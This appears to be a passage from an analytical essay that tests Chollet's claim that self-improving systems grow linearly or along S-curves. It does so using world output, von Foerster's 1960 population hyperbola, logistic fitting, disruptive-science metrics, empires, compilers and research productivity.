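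Catch-up growth also ends. In units of the 1947 American level, TFP in the euro area rose by 0.037 a year from 1947 to 1990 but by only 0.016 from 1991 to 2019, according to Philippon. In Japan the increment fell from 0.029 to 0.012, while in the United States it stayed close to 0.025. Once they had caught up, the euro area and Japan slowed to below the American pace. If today's fast-growing economies also slow as they get richer, world growth should fall towards the rate of the richest countries. On that basis, Roodman considers 2.5% a year or less a reasonable expectation for this century, before he brings in his long-run model.

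### A test on output since 2000

World output doubled from $36.8 trillion in 2000 to $73.6 trillion in 2019. An exponential through these two figures grows by 3.7% a year, and a straight line gains $1.94 trillion a year. Roodman puts output in 2007 at about $50 trillion, which allows a rough check on the years in between. The line gives $50.4 trillion for that year and the exponential $47.5 trillion. The average gain was about $1.9 trillion a year before 2007 and $2.0 trillion after it, so the line fits better. But 2007 was a boom year, the last before the financial crisis, so growth measured from it looks slower.

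The two curves give different forecasts for the years after 2019.

| Year | Output at a constant rate (trillions) | Gain that year (trillions) | Output with constant increments (trillions) | Growth rate that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $76.3 | $2.7 | $75.5 | 2.6% |
| 2021 | $79.2 | $2.8 | $77.5 | 2.6% |
| 2022 | $82.1 | $2.9 | $79.4 | 2.5% |
| 2023 | $85.2 | $3.1 | $81.3 | 2.4% |
| 2024 | $88.3 | $3.2 | $83.3 | 2.4% |
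| 2025 | $91.6 | $3.3 | $85.2 | 2.3% |
| 2026 | $95.0 | $3.4 | $87.2 | 2.3% |
| 2038 | $147.2 | $5.3 | $110.4 | 1.8% |

With constant increments, growth averages 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2038. With a constant rate, output doubles again by 2038.

The pandemic disrupted both forecasts. In the IMF's estimates, world output fell about 3% in 2020, rose more than 6% in 2021 and then grew 3% to 4% a year through 2024. This put 2024 output about 14% above its 2019 level, or near $84 trillion in Roodman's dollars, though the conversion is approximate because the IMF uses newer prices. The forecast for 2024 was $83.3 trillion with constant increments and $88.3 trillion with a constant growth rate, so the linear forecast was much closer on this comparison.

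However, the linear forecast was close partly because of the pandemic. If we restart both forecasts from the actual level in 2021, about $76 trillion, a constant rate gives $84.8 trillion for 2024 and constant increments give $81.8 trillion. The actual figure is closer to the constant-rate forecast. Restarting seems reasonable, since Lange and his co-authors found little sign that output returns to its old trend after a shock. But growth in 2022 still included some recovery from the pandemic, which favours the constant rate, and three years are far too few to distinguish the two curves.

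Ten years without another shock of that size would be enough to distinguish a constant rate from constant increments. Starting from $84 trillion in 2024, output would reach about $121 trillion in 2034 at a constant rate and about $103 trillion with constant increments.

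## Sigmoid growth: world population, technologies and the problem of seeing a ceiling in advance

World population grew faster and faster for centuries, and then its growth slowed. The slowdown began within a few years of a famous forecast that it would not happen, so we can check what the forecasters could have learned from their data.

### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois. The fitted formula is

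N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The bracket is the time left until the population becomes infinite, in mid-November 2026. The stated error on that date was 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. It would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population and wanted to draw attention to the danger of such growth.

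The three authors knew the logistic equation and accepted it for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes, which compete for food when crowded, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise. But they assumed that a larger human population would grow at a higher rate, because people can communicate and work together against nature. Their fit corresponds to a feedback exponent p of about 2.01, almost the same as in Kremer's simplest model. With this exponent, each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960, 66 years remained, so the population should have doubled by 1993.

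The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population. The figures for 1974, 1987, 2022 and October 2026 come from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.0 | 7% higher |
| 1974 | 3.56 | 4.0 | 12% higher |
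| 1987 | 4.72 | 5.0 | 6% higher |
| 1993 | 5.56 | 5.6 | about equal |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.1 | 13% lower |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 | 81% lower |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 | more than 99% lower |

For three decades, the formula erred only by predicting too few people. Demographers and mathematicians had written to *Science* to attack it as "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). But in a 2026 essay described in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found that the formula consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

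### Why population stopped following the curve

Umpleby's title was correct, but growth had been slowing for about twenty years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s at a little over 2% a year. Between 1974 and 1987 the population grew by an average of 1.7% a year, while the formula required 2.2%. The population stayed above the curve because it had been 12% ahead in 1974, and the slower growth would not erase that lead until about 1993. Anyone who compared only totals with the formula would have noticed the change about two decades late.

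The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, and the economic demographer Dean Spears, in Popular Science, both attribute the rapid population growth of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality, especially among children. Once most children survive, growth can accelerate further only if people have more of them, but people chose to have fewer. Women gained education, paid work and contraception, and many families moved to cities, where children no longer helped on a farm. Surveys that Ediev cites find that people almost everywhere want about two children.

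"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, correctly predicted that food would not run out. It also said that for growth to stop, birth rates would have to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family. It expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and to require a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", perhaps with heavy taxes on larger families. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Some governments did use coercion, including China with its one-child policy from 1979. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without it, and their fall in nearly every part of the world supports him.

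Population growth therefore slowed because richer families stopped using extra income to have more children, which ended Kremer's loop. This does not fit easily among Chollet's three causes, since farmers could feed more people than ever and no bottleneck stopped growth. A self-improving system needs someone to keep reinvesting its results, and here people preferred to use them in other ways.

No analysis of the 24 estimates could have revealed this, because they contained only totals, and a total can rise either because more children are born or because fewer die. Birth and death figures did contain useful information, and Spears says population specialists already understood in 1960 why growth could not keep accelerating.

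Simple arithmetic would also have ruled out the last part of the curve. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which comes to 5% a year in 2007 and 99% a year in November 2025. Ediev notes that biological limits on the number of children a woman can have make such growth impossible. But because these limits apply to the growth rate, a population held back by them alone would have kept growing exponentially, by several per cent a year. The plateau that demographers now expect could not have been predicted from them.

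### What the margins of error left out

According to the 1960 paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his day to predict the date when population would become infinite to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The paper put the margin in 1960 at about ten years and added that it was extending the data by only 4%.

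Those margins describe how precisely the data determine the date, assuming the formula keeps working. They leave out the chance that it stops working, which turned out to be the larger risk. The 4% is also misleading because it counts calendar years since the time of Christ. On the fitted curve, the population had doubled about five times over those two millennia, and the forecast required infinitely many more doublings.

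Population had probably left a hyperbola before. Nielsen fitted separate hyperbolas to three periods, and one can calculate from his published parameters when each would have reached infinity:

| Period of the fit | Date of infinite population |
|---|---|
| 10,000–500 BCE | 103 CE |
| 500–1200 CE | 2013 |
| 1400–1950 CE | 2037 |

Birchenall similarly estimates that an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* describes the early data differently. Using figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023, it finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling roughly every 2,000 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030. Nielsen and Yakovenko disagree about how population grew for most of the past twelve thousand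 years, but their modern hyperbolas are close to the one from 1960.

World output shows even more clearly that a close fit can mislead. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, fitted Maddison's output figures for the years 1 to 1973 with a curve that rises with the inverse square of the time remaining until it becomes infinite, which corresponds to p = 1.5. The curve accounts for 99.86% of the variation in the data, but it reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. Most of the variation in such a series comes from the steep rise at the end, so almost any curve with a similar rise will fit well by this measure.

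### Whether population is now on an S-curve

World population grew by about 77 million a year between 1974 and 1987, by 85 million a year from 1987 to 2000, and by 86 million a year from 2000 to 2022. After centuries of acceleration, it has been growing almost linearly for about fifty years. A logistic curve also looks nearly straight around its midpoint, so we cannot tell from the totals alone whether population is heading for a ceiling or will keep growing by similar amounts each year.

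The United Nations expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). Such projections use births, deaths and the ages of people already alive, which is a much better basis than extending a curve through past totals. They still depend on how many children people will want. Birchenall warns against treating today's low birth rates as permanent, the way von Foerster and his co-authors treated the growth of their time as a law.

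Even if the projection is right, the logistic equation describes population as badly as it describes world output, because population's growth rate rose for most of history and began to fall only in the 1960s. A logistic curve also levels off near its ceiling, while the UN expects population to peak and then decline. World population is sigmoidal only in the loose sense that it rose steeply and then started to level off.

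In that loose sense, world population is the best example so far for Chollet's view that self-improving systems end up growing linearly or along an S-curve. But it doesn't support his claim that they cannot grow exponentially, since it grew faster than exponentially for centuries before it slowed.

### How close a ceiling must be before it shows

Suppose that growth really is logistic, so that the ceiling K slows it from the beginning. The level divided by the remaining room, x/(K − x), then grows exactly exponentially at the rate s:

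x/(K − x) = x₀/(K − x₀) · e^(st)

Multiplying both sides by K − x gives

x = x₀·e^(st) · (K − x)/(K − x₀)

The part before the dot is exponential growth from the same start at the same initial rate. The logistic curve is this exponential multiplied by (K − x)/(K − x₀). If growth starts at 1 and the ceiling is 100, this factor is 90/99 when x reaches 10, so the logistic curve is only 9% below the exponential after growing tenfold.

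In practice the difference is even harder to see, because a forecaster has to estimate the starting level and initial growth rate from the data. An exponential that starts slightly higher and grows slightly more slowly will remove most of the gap. The last column of the table gives the largest remaining gap between the logistic curve and the exponential that fits it most closely.

| Level reached (ceiling 100) | Gap to the exponential with the same start and initial rate | Largest gap to the closest exponential |
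|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 19% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 29% | 6% |
| 50 | 49% | 14% |

The 24 estimates that von Foerster and his co-authors used differed from their curve by about 7% on average. With errors of that size, an exponential and a logistic curve are hard to tell apart until growth has reached about a third of the ceiling. Nielsen finds that independent estimates of world population differ from their average by up to 10% between 400 and 1850 and by 1.5% after 1850. The true errors may be larger, since compilers often copied one another. Even errors of 1.5% would hide a ceiling at ten times the current level.

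More data help if the errors are independent. A hundred measurements with independent errors of 7% determine an average to within 0.7%, enough to detect a gap of a few per cent. But the deviations in a real series usually last for years, as wars, recessions and epidemics do. A forecaster who sees growth fall below an exponential for a decade cannot easily tell whether the cause is a ceiling or a temporary setback.

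Even when a curve is known to be logistic, its ceiling can be hard to estimate. Suppose data follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 but end at 10. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 50 can fit them to within about 1.5%, and so can an exponential, which has no ceiling. The data therefore show little about the ceiling except that it is probably not close to 10. Once the data reach 50, no exponential fits well, but a logistic curve with a ceiling of 150 still fits to within about 6%. If the data contain errors of that size, a forecaster could know that a plateau is coming and still overestimate its height by half.

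Early data can also rule out a low ceiling much more easily than a high one. Lowering the assumed ceiling towards the current level soon bends the curve visibly, but raising it from ten to a thousand times the current level hardly changes the fit. A forecast of the ceiling from early data should therefore have a very wide range, possibly with no upper limit.

The most reliable sign of a coming ceiling is a fall in yearly gains, which on a logistic curve begins once the total passes half the ceiling. If world population peaks at 10.3 billion, it passed the halfway point in the late 1980s, around when Umpleby found it still ahead of schedule.

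For population, though, the table is too optimistic. It is based on the assumption that the ceiling has slowed growth all along, so that sufficiently accurate data would reveal it. In 1960 the world had 29% of the population that the UN now expects at the peak. On a logistic curve, the growth rate would by then have fallen 29% from its initial level, but it was close to the highest in history. Better estimates of past population would not have revealed the ceiling, because the change that limited growth had not yet happened in most of the world.

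### How S-curves add up

The growth of a single technology often slows for reasons that do not apply to its successor. Suppose that a new technology appears every 20 years, and that each follows its own S-curve, with a ceiling twice as high as the one before. In 20 years, each technology's successor will have reached the stage that technology is at today, but at twice the height. The total therefore doubles every 20 years. Apart from small waves, it grows exponentially, even though every technology in it reaches a plateau.

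The same S-curves can produce other totals if their timing or their heights change:

- If every new technology has the same ceiling as the last, the total rises by the same amount every 20 years, which is linear growth.
- If the ceilings double but each interval is a fixed fraction shorter than the one before, the total grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date.
- If no successor appears, the total levels off with the last technology.

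The individual curves have the same shape in each case. The growth of the total depends on how often successors arrive and how much higher they can go. A successor must also grow faster than the total at first, or it would never become important.

Computer hardware is a familiar case of roughly exponential growth through several technologies. Engineers built computers from electromechanical relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors and finally integrated circuits. Each of the earlier technologies had its own limits. Tubes, for example, were bulky and hot, and they burned out. But the amount of computing that a dollar buys kept growing, because engineers moved to something better. A forecaster in 1950 who correctly identified the limits of vacuum tubes, and assumed they applied to computers in general, would have badly underestimated later growth.

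Methods of obtaining food have raised the limits on human population in a similar way. Korotayev estimates that hunting and gathering could support no more than about 10 million people, because wild food is limited. Farming raised that limit, and more intensive farming raised it again. In 1960, Edward Deevey plotted world population over a million years on logarithmic scales. Roodman describes three waves in the graph, one each for toolmaking, farming and industry. Together they roughly follow a straight line that leads to infinity around the present. Their sum grew faster than exponentially here because the waves came at ever shorter intervals. Deevey's early figures are speculative, so the separate plateaus are less certain than the overall rise.

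Chollet could cite the levelling off of each technology in such a record, and Yudkowsky the continued growth of the total. A claim that growth is sigmoidal therefore needs to specify whether it refers to one technology or to the system that keeps replacing its technologies. If vacuum tubes, a crop variety or a way of training AI models reaches a plateau, that alone does not show that the whole system will level off.

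Stacked S-curves are a weak basis for optimism too. Each logistic curve has three adjustable parameters, so five curves have fifteen, enough to fit almost any rising series after the fact. We can't tell from the fit when the next curve will begin, or whether there will be one. People also tend to pick examples in which a successor technology did arrive, such as computing, where this happened several times in a row. They rarely include technologies that reached a limit and stayed there.

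A convincing forecast that a whole system will plateau has to explain why the next technology would not raise the plateau. For population, the explanation is that better crops could let the planet feed far more than 10 billion people, but they would not make parents want more children.

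## Science, empires, invested capital and compilers as self-improving systems

Chollet relied on examples other than population and output. In the passages that MIRI reproduced, he wrote that most systems improve themselves, citing science, military empires, personal investing and mechatronics (the engineering of robots and similar machines). He explained how empires, investments and robots build on their own results but gave no figures for their growth.

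### Chollet's examples from science

Besides physics, Chollet named mathematics, which he thought was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920, and medicine, which he said had progressed linearly on essentially all its metrics for decades. In his 2012 essay, he also named computer science, where machines had become a million times faster since 1960 but libraries of algorithms only a few times better. Except for medicine, these are one researcher's impressions, and other researchers have different ones. *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, a reply by the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), argued that scientific progress has been accelerating because earlier progress speeds up later progress.

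Medicine does have units. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel found that women's life expectancy in whichever country led the world had risen by almost three months a year since 1840. This straight line may be the best single series in Chollet's favour. But the same progress can be exponential in another unit. An adult's yearly risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so it rises by about 9% per year of age. If the risk at every age falls by 2% a year, people reach any given level of risk about 0.23 years later than they did the year before, and life expectancy rises by nearly three months a year. A constant percentage fall in death rates then appears as a constant gain in years of life. (Much of the early gain came from saving children, so this arithmetic fits recent decades better.)

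Chollet's figures for the growth of science raise a difficulty for his view. He estimated that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years between 1500 and 1900, then grew tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, which means doubling every 15 years. If discoveries had been getting harder just fast enough to cancel the earlier growth, the faster growth should have sped science up, unless discoveries also began to get harder more quickly at about the same time.

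In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an excerpt from his podcast interview, Chollet suggests why the two might keep pace with each other. He compares research to a market in which people expect linear progress. If they invest less and progress slows, some easier discoveries are left, and someone steps in to make them. This could explain a straight line, but science would then be linear partly because of how much people choose to invest in it, which is different from running into a limit.

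He also says in the excerpt that "you can absolutely accelerate any problem-solving process", but he doubts that the result is an explosion. In January 2025 he co-founded Ndea, an AI laboratory that aims to speed up scientific progress, so he evidently does not think the past pace is fixed.

### How scientists rank Nobel discoveries

Chollet later added a note to his 2012 essay saying that a 2018 article in The Atlantic by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen now provided data for it. Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Nielsen, a physicist, asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field was more important. Nanopolitan (2018) quotes a sample question, which compares the discovery of the neutron with that of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. In all, 93 physicists from leading departments judged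 1,370 pairs of physics discoveries. Collison and Nielsen grouped the discoveries by the decade when they were made, and estimated how likely a discovery from each decade was to be judged more important than one from another decade.

In the interview, Chollet described the graph as flat across all disciplines. A flat graph would mean that the average Nobel-winning discovery has stayed equally important. Because the number of prizes is roughly fixed, each decade would then add about the same amount, which would support linear progress.

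The actual results are less uniform. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* reports that physicists rated the 1910s to 1930s highest, when quantum mechanics emerged, and later decades lower. In chemistry and medicine, the second half of the century scored higher than the first, with no obvious trend within that half. On this measure, physics has progressed more slowly than linearly since the 1930s, while chemistry and medicine sped up around the middle of the century and then progressed roughly linearly.

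The fixed number of prizes is also the survey's main weakness. If scientists made ten times as many great discoveries, the number of prizes would stay the same. Clancy argues that the winners should then get better, because the committees can choose from a larger pool. How much better depends on how much discoveries vary in importance. If their importance followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 would be 3.9. Even a tenfold expansion of science would then improve the winners only modestly, and a survey could easily miss that.

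The graph ends with the 1980s. Collison and Nielsen explain, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won the physics prize by then. Clancy finds a similar delay across the science prizes. Before the 1970s, about 90% of the papers behind an award had appeared in the previous twenty years, but by 2015 only about half had. Recent work may be weaker, or the committees may be working through a backlog. Clancy doubts that a backlog fully explains the delay, since the committee honoured the gene-editing method CRISPR within a decade.

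Some measures do not depend on what scientists admire. Clancy describes one that counts the different topics in a fixed sample of 10,000 topic phrases from paper titles. The count rose over most of the twentieth century, but its growth slowed to a stop some time after the 1970s. Another study counted the different keywords that researchers gave their own papers from 1999 to 2013. That number kept growing, though more slowly than the number of papers, which grew exponentially. If each keyword stands for a subject of research, science was still expanding in those years, but more slowly than exponentially.

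### The dispute over disruptive papers

Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, tried to measure how often a paper sends its field in a new direction. They used the CD index, which compares how later papers cite a given paper and the works in its reference list. For a paper X, one takes the papers published in the next five years and counts:

- F, the papers that cite X but none of X's references
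- B, the papers that cite both X and at least one of its references
- R, the papers that cite at least one of X's references but not X

The index is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's CD index is close to 1 if later researchers cite the paper but not the work that came before it, and close to −1 if they nearly always cite it together with older work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A Nobel-winning 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences.

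Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed most of this decline to papers whose database entries list no references. For such a paper B and R are zero, so a single later citation gives it the highest possible score of 1. About 4% of the papers in the original data had this score. A fault in the plotting software left them out of the charts of the score distribution, but they still counted towards the averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also checked 100 papers with no recorded references against a second database and found that 93 did have references. As record-keeping improved, such entries became rarer, which would lower the average score even if science had not changed.

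Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that much of the problem came from that second database. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in their original source, and 45 of those had proper references there. The critics' sample also included 456 *For Dummies* guides and other books that nobody would expect to contain references. When Park and colleagues applied the critics' statistical correction to their own data, the index for papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, almost as much as the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

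*Nature* published the criticism and the reply on 12 August 2026. In the 2024 title, artefacts "are the hidden drivers" of the decline. In the published title, as given by VUB (2026), the critics' university in Brussels, they only "can partially drive" it. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, calls the remaining decline large, while The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports the critics' view that most of the decline goes away. Both descriptions can be accurate. The uncorrected index fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so the corrected fall of 0.082 is roughly a fifth as large. The comparison is approximate because the corrected figure also adjusts for changes in how researchers cite.

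Longer reference lists also push the index towards zero, as Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) point out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. If F is 10, B is 5 and R is 35, the index is 0.1. If later papers cite more old work and R doubles, the index drops to about 0.06, although X is as disruptive as before. Park and colleagues recalculated the index without R and it still fell, whereas it stayed flat in simulations that shuffled the citations at random. That answers part of the objection, but not the more basic objection that Larrègue and Gingras (2026) raise in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists many other studies that found a decline, but several use versions of the same index, so they are not fully independent evidence.

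Even a real decline in the average would be weak evidence about the shape of progress, because Chollet's claim is about the total. If the average paper became half as disruptive while the number of papers quadrupled, the total would double. The 2021 paper also has a less discussed but more relevant result, that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed nearly constant while the number of all papers grew enormously. This fits Chollet's claim of linear growth. However, papers with missing references also get the highest scores, so errors in the records could seriously distort this count.

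### What "linear" counts, and who is to blame

As with chess ratings, whether progress in computer chips is linear depends on the unit. According to *Is Science Slowing Down?*, the number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year, and eighteen times as many people now work on the problem as in 1971. This progress is exponential if measured in transistors, but linear if each doubling counts as one achievement. Computer users care about the number of transistors. Chollet's comparisons of physics in different periods are closer to counting doublings.

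A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, suggests how progress could be almost linear without an exact balance between growing resources and growing difficulty. In its model, the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of the current level, so raising the level from a thousand to a million only doubles the speed. Each improvement still speeds up later ones, but growth is barely faster than linear. This seems a more natural explanation of "roughly linear" progress than an exact balance, although nobody has a scale for measuring scientific knowledge that would allow a test.

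Yudkowsky thought "linear" was an odd description of the past 10,000 years. He blamed bureaucracy for the recent pace, though he allowed that physics might be running out of things to discover. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* also blames institutions, on the grounds that researchers have better tools, easier access to knowledge and more colleagues than ever.

Park and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. They observe that disruptiveness fell in a similar way in every field, and it seems unlikely that all fields would run out of easy discoveries together. But faulty records in a shared database would also affect every field, so this argument depends on the quality of the data. If institutions are the main cause, linear progress results from how people currently organise research, and a self-improving system organised differently would not necessarily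 progress linearly.

### Empires

An empire's territory is easier to measure than scientific progress. Land brings in taxes and soldiers, which an empire can use to conquer more. In the late 1970s the political scientist Rein Taagepera estimated the areas of many empires at different dates and found that their expansion often followed an S-curve. The table uses his estimates for Rome.

| Year | Area (million km²) | Average gain per year since the previous date (km²) |
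|---|---|---|
| 200 BCE | 0.36 | – |
| 100 BCE | 1.2 | 8,400 |
| 50 BCE | 1.95 | 15,000 |
| 25 BCE | 2.75 | 32,000 |
| 117 CE | 5.0 | 16,000 |

Rome gained land fastest when it was at about half of its maximum size, as on a logistic curve. Chollet's three causes also fit well. The army could not be everywhere, each new province was further from the capital, and neighbours fought back. This is the clearest sigmoid of all his examples, although empires eventually shrink instead of staying at their maximum size.

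The ceiling on an empire's size rose as horses, ships and telegraphs made it possible to rule at greater distances. The Mongols ruled about 24 million square kilometres around 1300, and the British Empire covered about 35 million after the First World War. These empires therefore form another set of stacked S-curves, with a final limit set by the earth's 149 million square kilometres of land.

### Invested capital and machines that make machines

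Money invested at a fixed rate grows exponentially by definition, with a feedback exponent of exactly 1. One cent invested in the year 1 at 2% above inflation would now be worth about $2.6 quadrillion, more than twenty times what the world produces in a year. But few fortunes grow undisturbed for long, because owners spend their money, borrowers default, governments tax or confiscate wealth, and wars destroy it.

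Benjamin Franklin tried to prevent the first of these. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young craftsmen at 5%. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. The cities could then spend £100,000, and the rest would grow to about £4 million in the second century. In 1990 Boston's fund held close to $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, both worth less than the £4 million he had projected, partly because apprenticeships declined and fewer craftsmen were left to borrow the money. Still, both funds had grown several hundredfold before adjusting for inflation, so the interruptions slowed their growth but didn't stop it.

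An investor's exponent also stays at 1 only while their fortune is small compared with the economy. One person can double their savings without affecting interest rates, but if everyone did so, the additional machines and buildings would earn less than the existing ones, as in Solow's growth model. Personal investing is therefore a counterexample to "cannot achieve exponential progress" only for a small part of a larger system.

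Chollet argues that in mechatronics, better robots can manufacture better robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 526,000 new industrial robots in 2021 and 542,000 in 2024. Because additions were nearly constant, the number in use grew roughly linearly in those years, after faster growth in the 2010s. However, these figures do not measure how good the robots are, and they depend largely on demand from car and electronics factories. The screw-cutting lathe is an older example of the loop. Around 1800, toolmakers used accurate screws to build lathes that could cut still more accurate screws. Every round also involved skilled people and better measuring instruments, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the machines.

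### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a computer can run. An optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that the program runs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own source code. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has used this as a real example of software that improves itself.

Suppose that a new optimising compiler makes any program run three times as fast as an old compiler would:

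- The old compiler translates the new compiler's source code. The result, version 1, produces fast programs but is slow itself, because the old compiler did not optimise it. It needs 30 minutes to compile a compiler.
- Version 1 compiles the same source code. The result, version 2, does exactly the same work in 10 minutes.
- Version 2 compiles the source code again. The result, version 3, is identical to version 2 and also needs 10 minutes.

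The gain comes only once, because all three versions follow the same source code. A faster compiler carries out its optimisations sooner but has no new ones. Developers of the widely used GCC compiler rely on this when they test it by building it three times and checking that the second and third versions match. Further improvement requires a programmer to write a better optimisation.

A compiler that optimizes itself plateaus without any bottleneck or outside resistance. A program can therefore make itself faster without getting better at making further improvements. The compiler is a very limited model of a self-improving AI, because it applies only the optimizations it was given and doesn't search for others.

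### Whether a narrower definition changes the tally

Yudkowsky complains that Chollet defines self-improving systems too broadly. Sorting the cases by the narrowest definition they meet can test whether this matters. The loosest definition requires only that more of something leads to still more of it. A stricter one also requires that the system's results improve its methods. The strictest covers only a mind or program that rebuilds itself.

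| System | Shape of growth | Narrowest definition it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons in Fermi's reactor | Exponential | More leads to more |
| Empires | S-curve, then decline | More leads to more |
| Invested capital | Exponential, with interruptions | More leads to more |
| World output | Accelerating over the long run | Improves its methods |
| Science | Disputed, perhaps linear in discoveries | Improves its methods |
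| Machines that make machines | No good measure | Improves its methods |
| Compiler | One gain, then none | Rebuilds itself |

Under the loosest definition of a self-improving system, the examples show almost every shape of growth, so they don't support Chollet's rule that such systems tend towards linear or sigmoidal growth. They don't establish a different rule either, because people chose these well-known examples to make a point. The middle definition excludes the clearest exponentials (capital and neutrons) and the clearest S-curve (empires), which leaves world output and science, the two cases Yudkowsky and Chollet were already arguing about.

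Only the compiler meets the strictest definition, and Chiang doubts that people could. In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, he points out that people with an I.Q. of 160 cannot raise someone else's from 70 to 100, although the idea of an intelligence explosion implies that this should be easier than raising their own. He argues that nobody has given good reason to expect an explosion, not that one is impossible. His comparison is weaker for software than for brains, because developers can change a program's code directly.

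Ord's more inclusive definition avoids this near-empty category because it counts the development of AI itself as a case. A narrower definition can therefore support Chollet's view if a compiler is the only case, or leave the question open if AI development also counts. Exponential growth is not the usual result under any of these definitions.

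## Whether diminishing returns force a plateau

Of Chollet's three causes of linear or sigmoidal progress, diminishing returns applies most widely, because any search that begins with the best prospects leaves worse ones for later. The argument that this leads to a plateau has three steps:

1. Each improvement makes the next one harder.
2. Each round of self-improvement therefore yields less than the one before.
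3. The total improvement therefore has a ceiling.

Good evidence supports step 1. Step 2 follows only if difficulty grows faster than the system's ability to improve itself, and step 3 follows only if the gains shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

### How much harder ideas are to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort devoted to it. If it takes twice as many researchers to keep crop yields growing by 2% a year, research productivity has halved. The paper estimates effort by dividing research spending by the earnings of skilled workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

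The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) explains the paper's data. For computer chips, the paper adds up the research spending of more than 35 companies, counting spending by conglomerates such as IBM only in proportion to their semiconductor patents. For crops, it compares average American yields with public and private spending on research into each crop. For the whole US economy, it compares productivity growth with all investment in intellectual property.

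The table shows some of the results. The exponent β measures how fast research productivity falls as the technology improves. The last column, calculated from β, shows how much more research it takes to achieve the same percentage growth once the technology has doubled.

| Technology | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | Research needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
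| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.6% | 0.2 | 1.15 times as much |
| US farm productivity | 1970–2007 | −2.4% | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −8.7% | 6.3 | 79 times |
| Corn yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | −5.0% | 3.7 | 13 times |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | +2.4% | −1.8 | 0.3 times |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.4% | 2.6 | 6 times |

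These figures come from a check in which Bloom and colleagues used GDP per person instead of graduates' wages to convert spending into a number of researchers. Their main measure uses wages, which gives steeper declines and the 18-fold rise in chip researchers mentioned earlier.

Only cotton shows the opposite trend. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews these results alongside other evidence and also finds that, in various fields, improving technology takes more and more research. Economists still build on this finding, for example in the growth model in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026).

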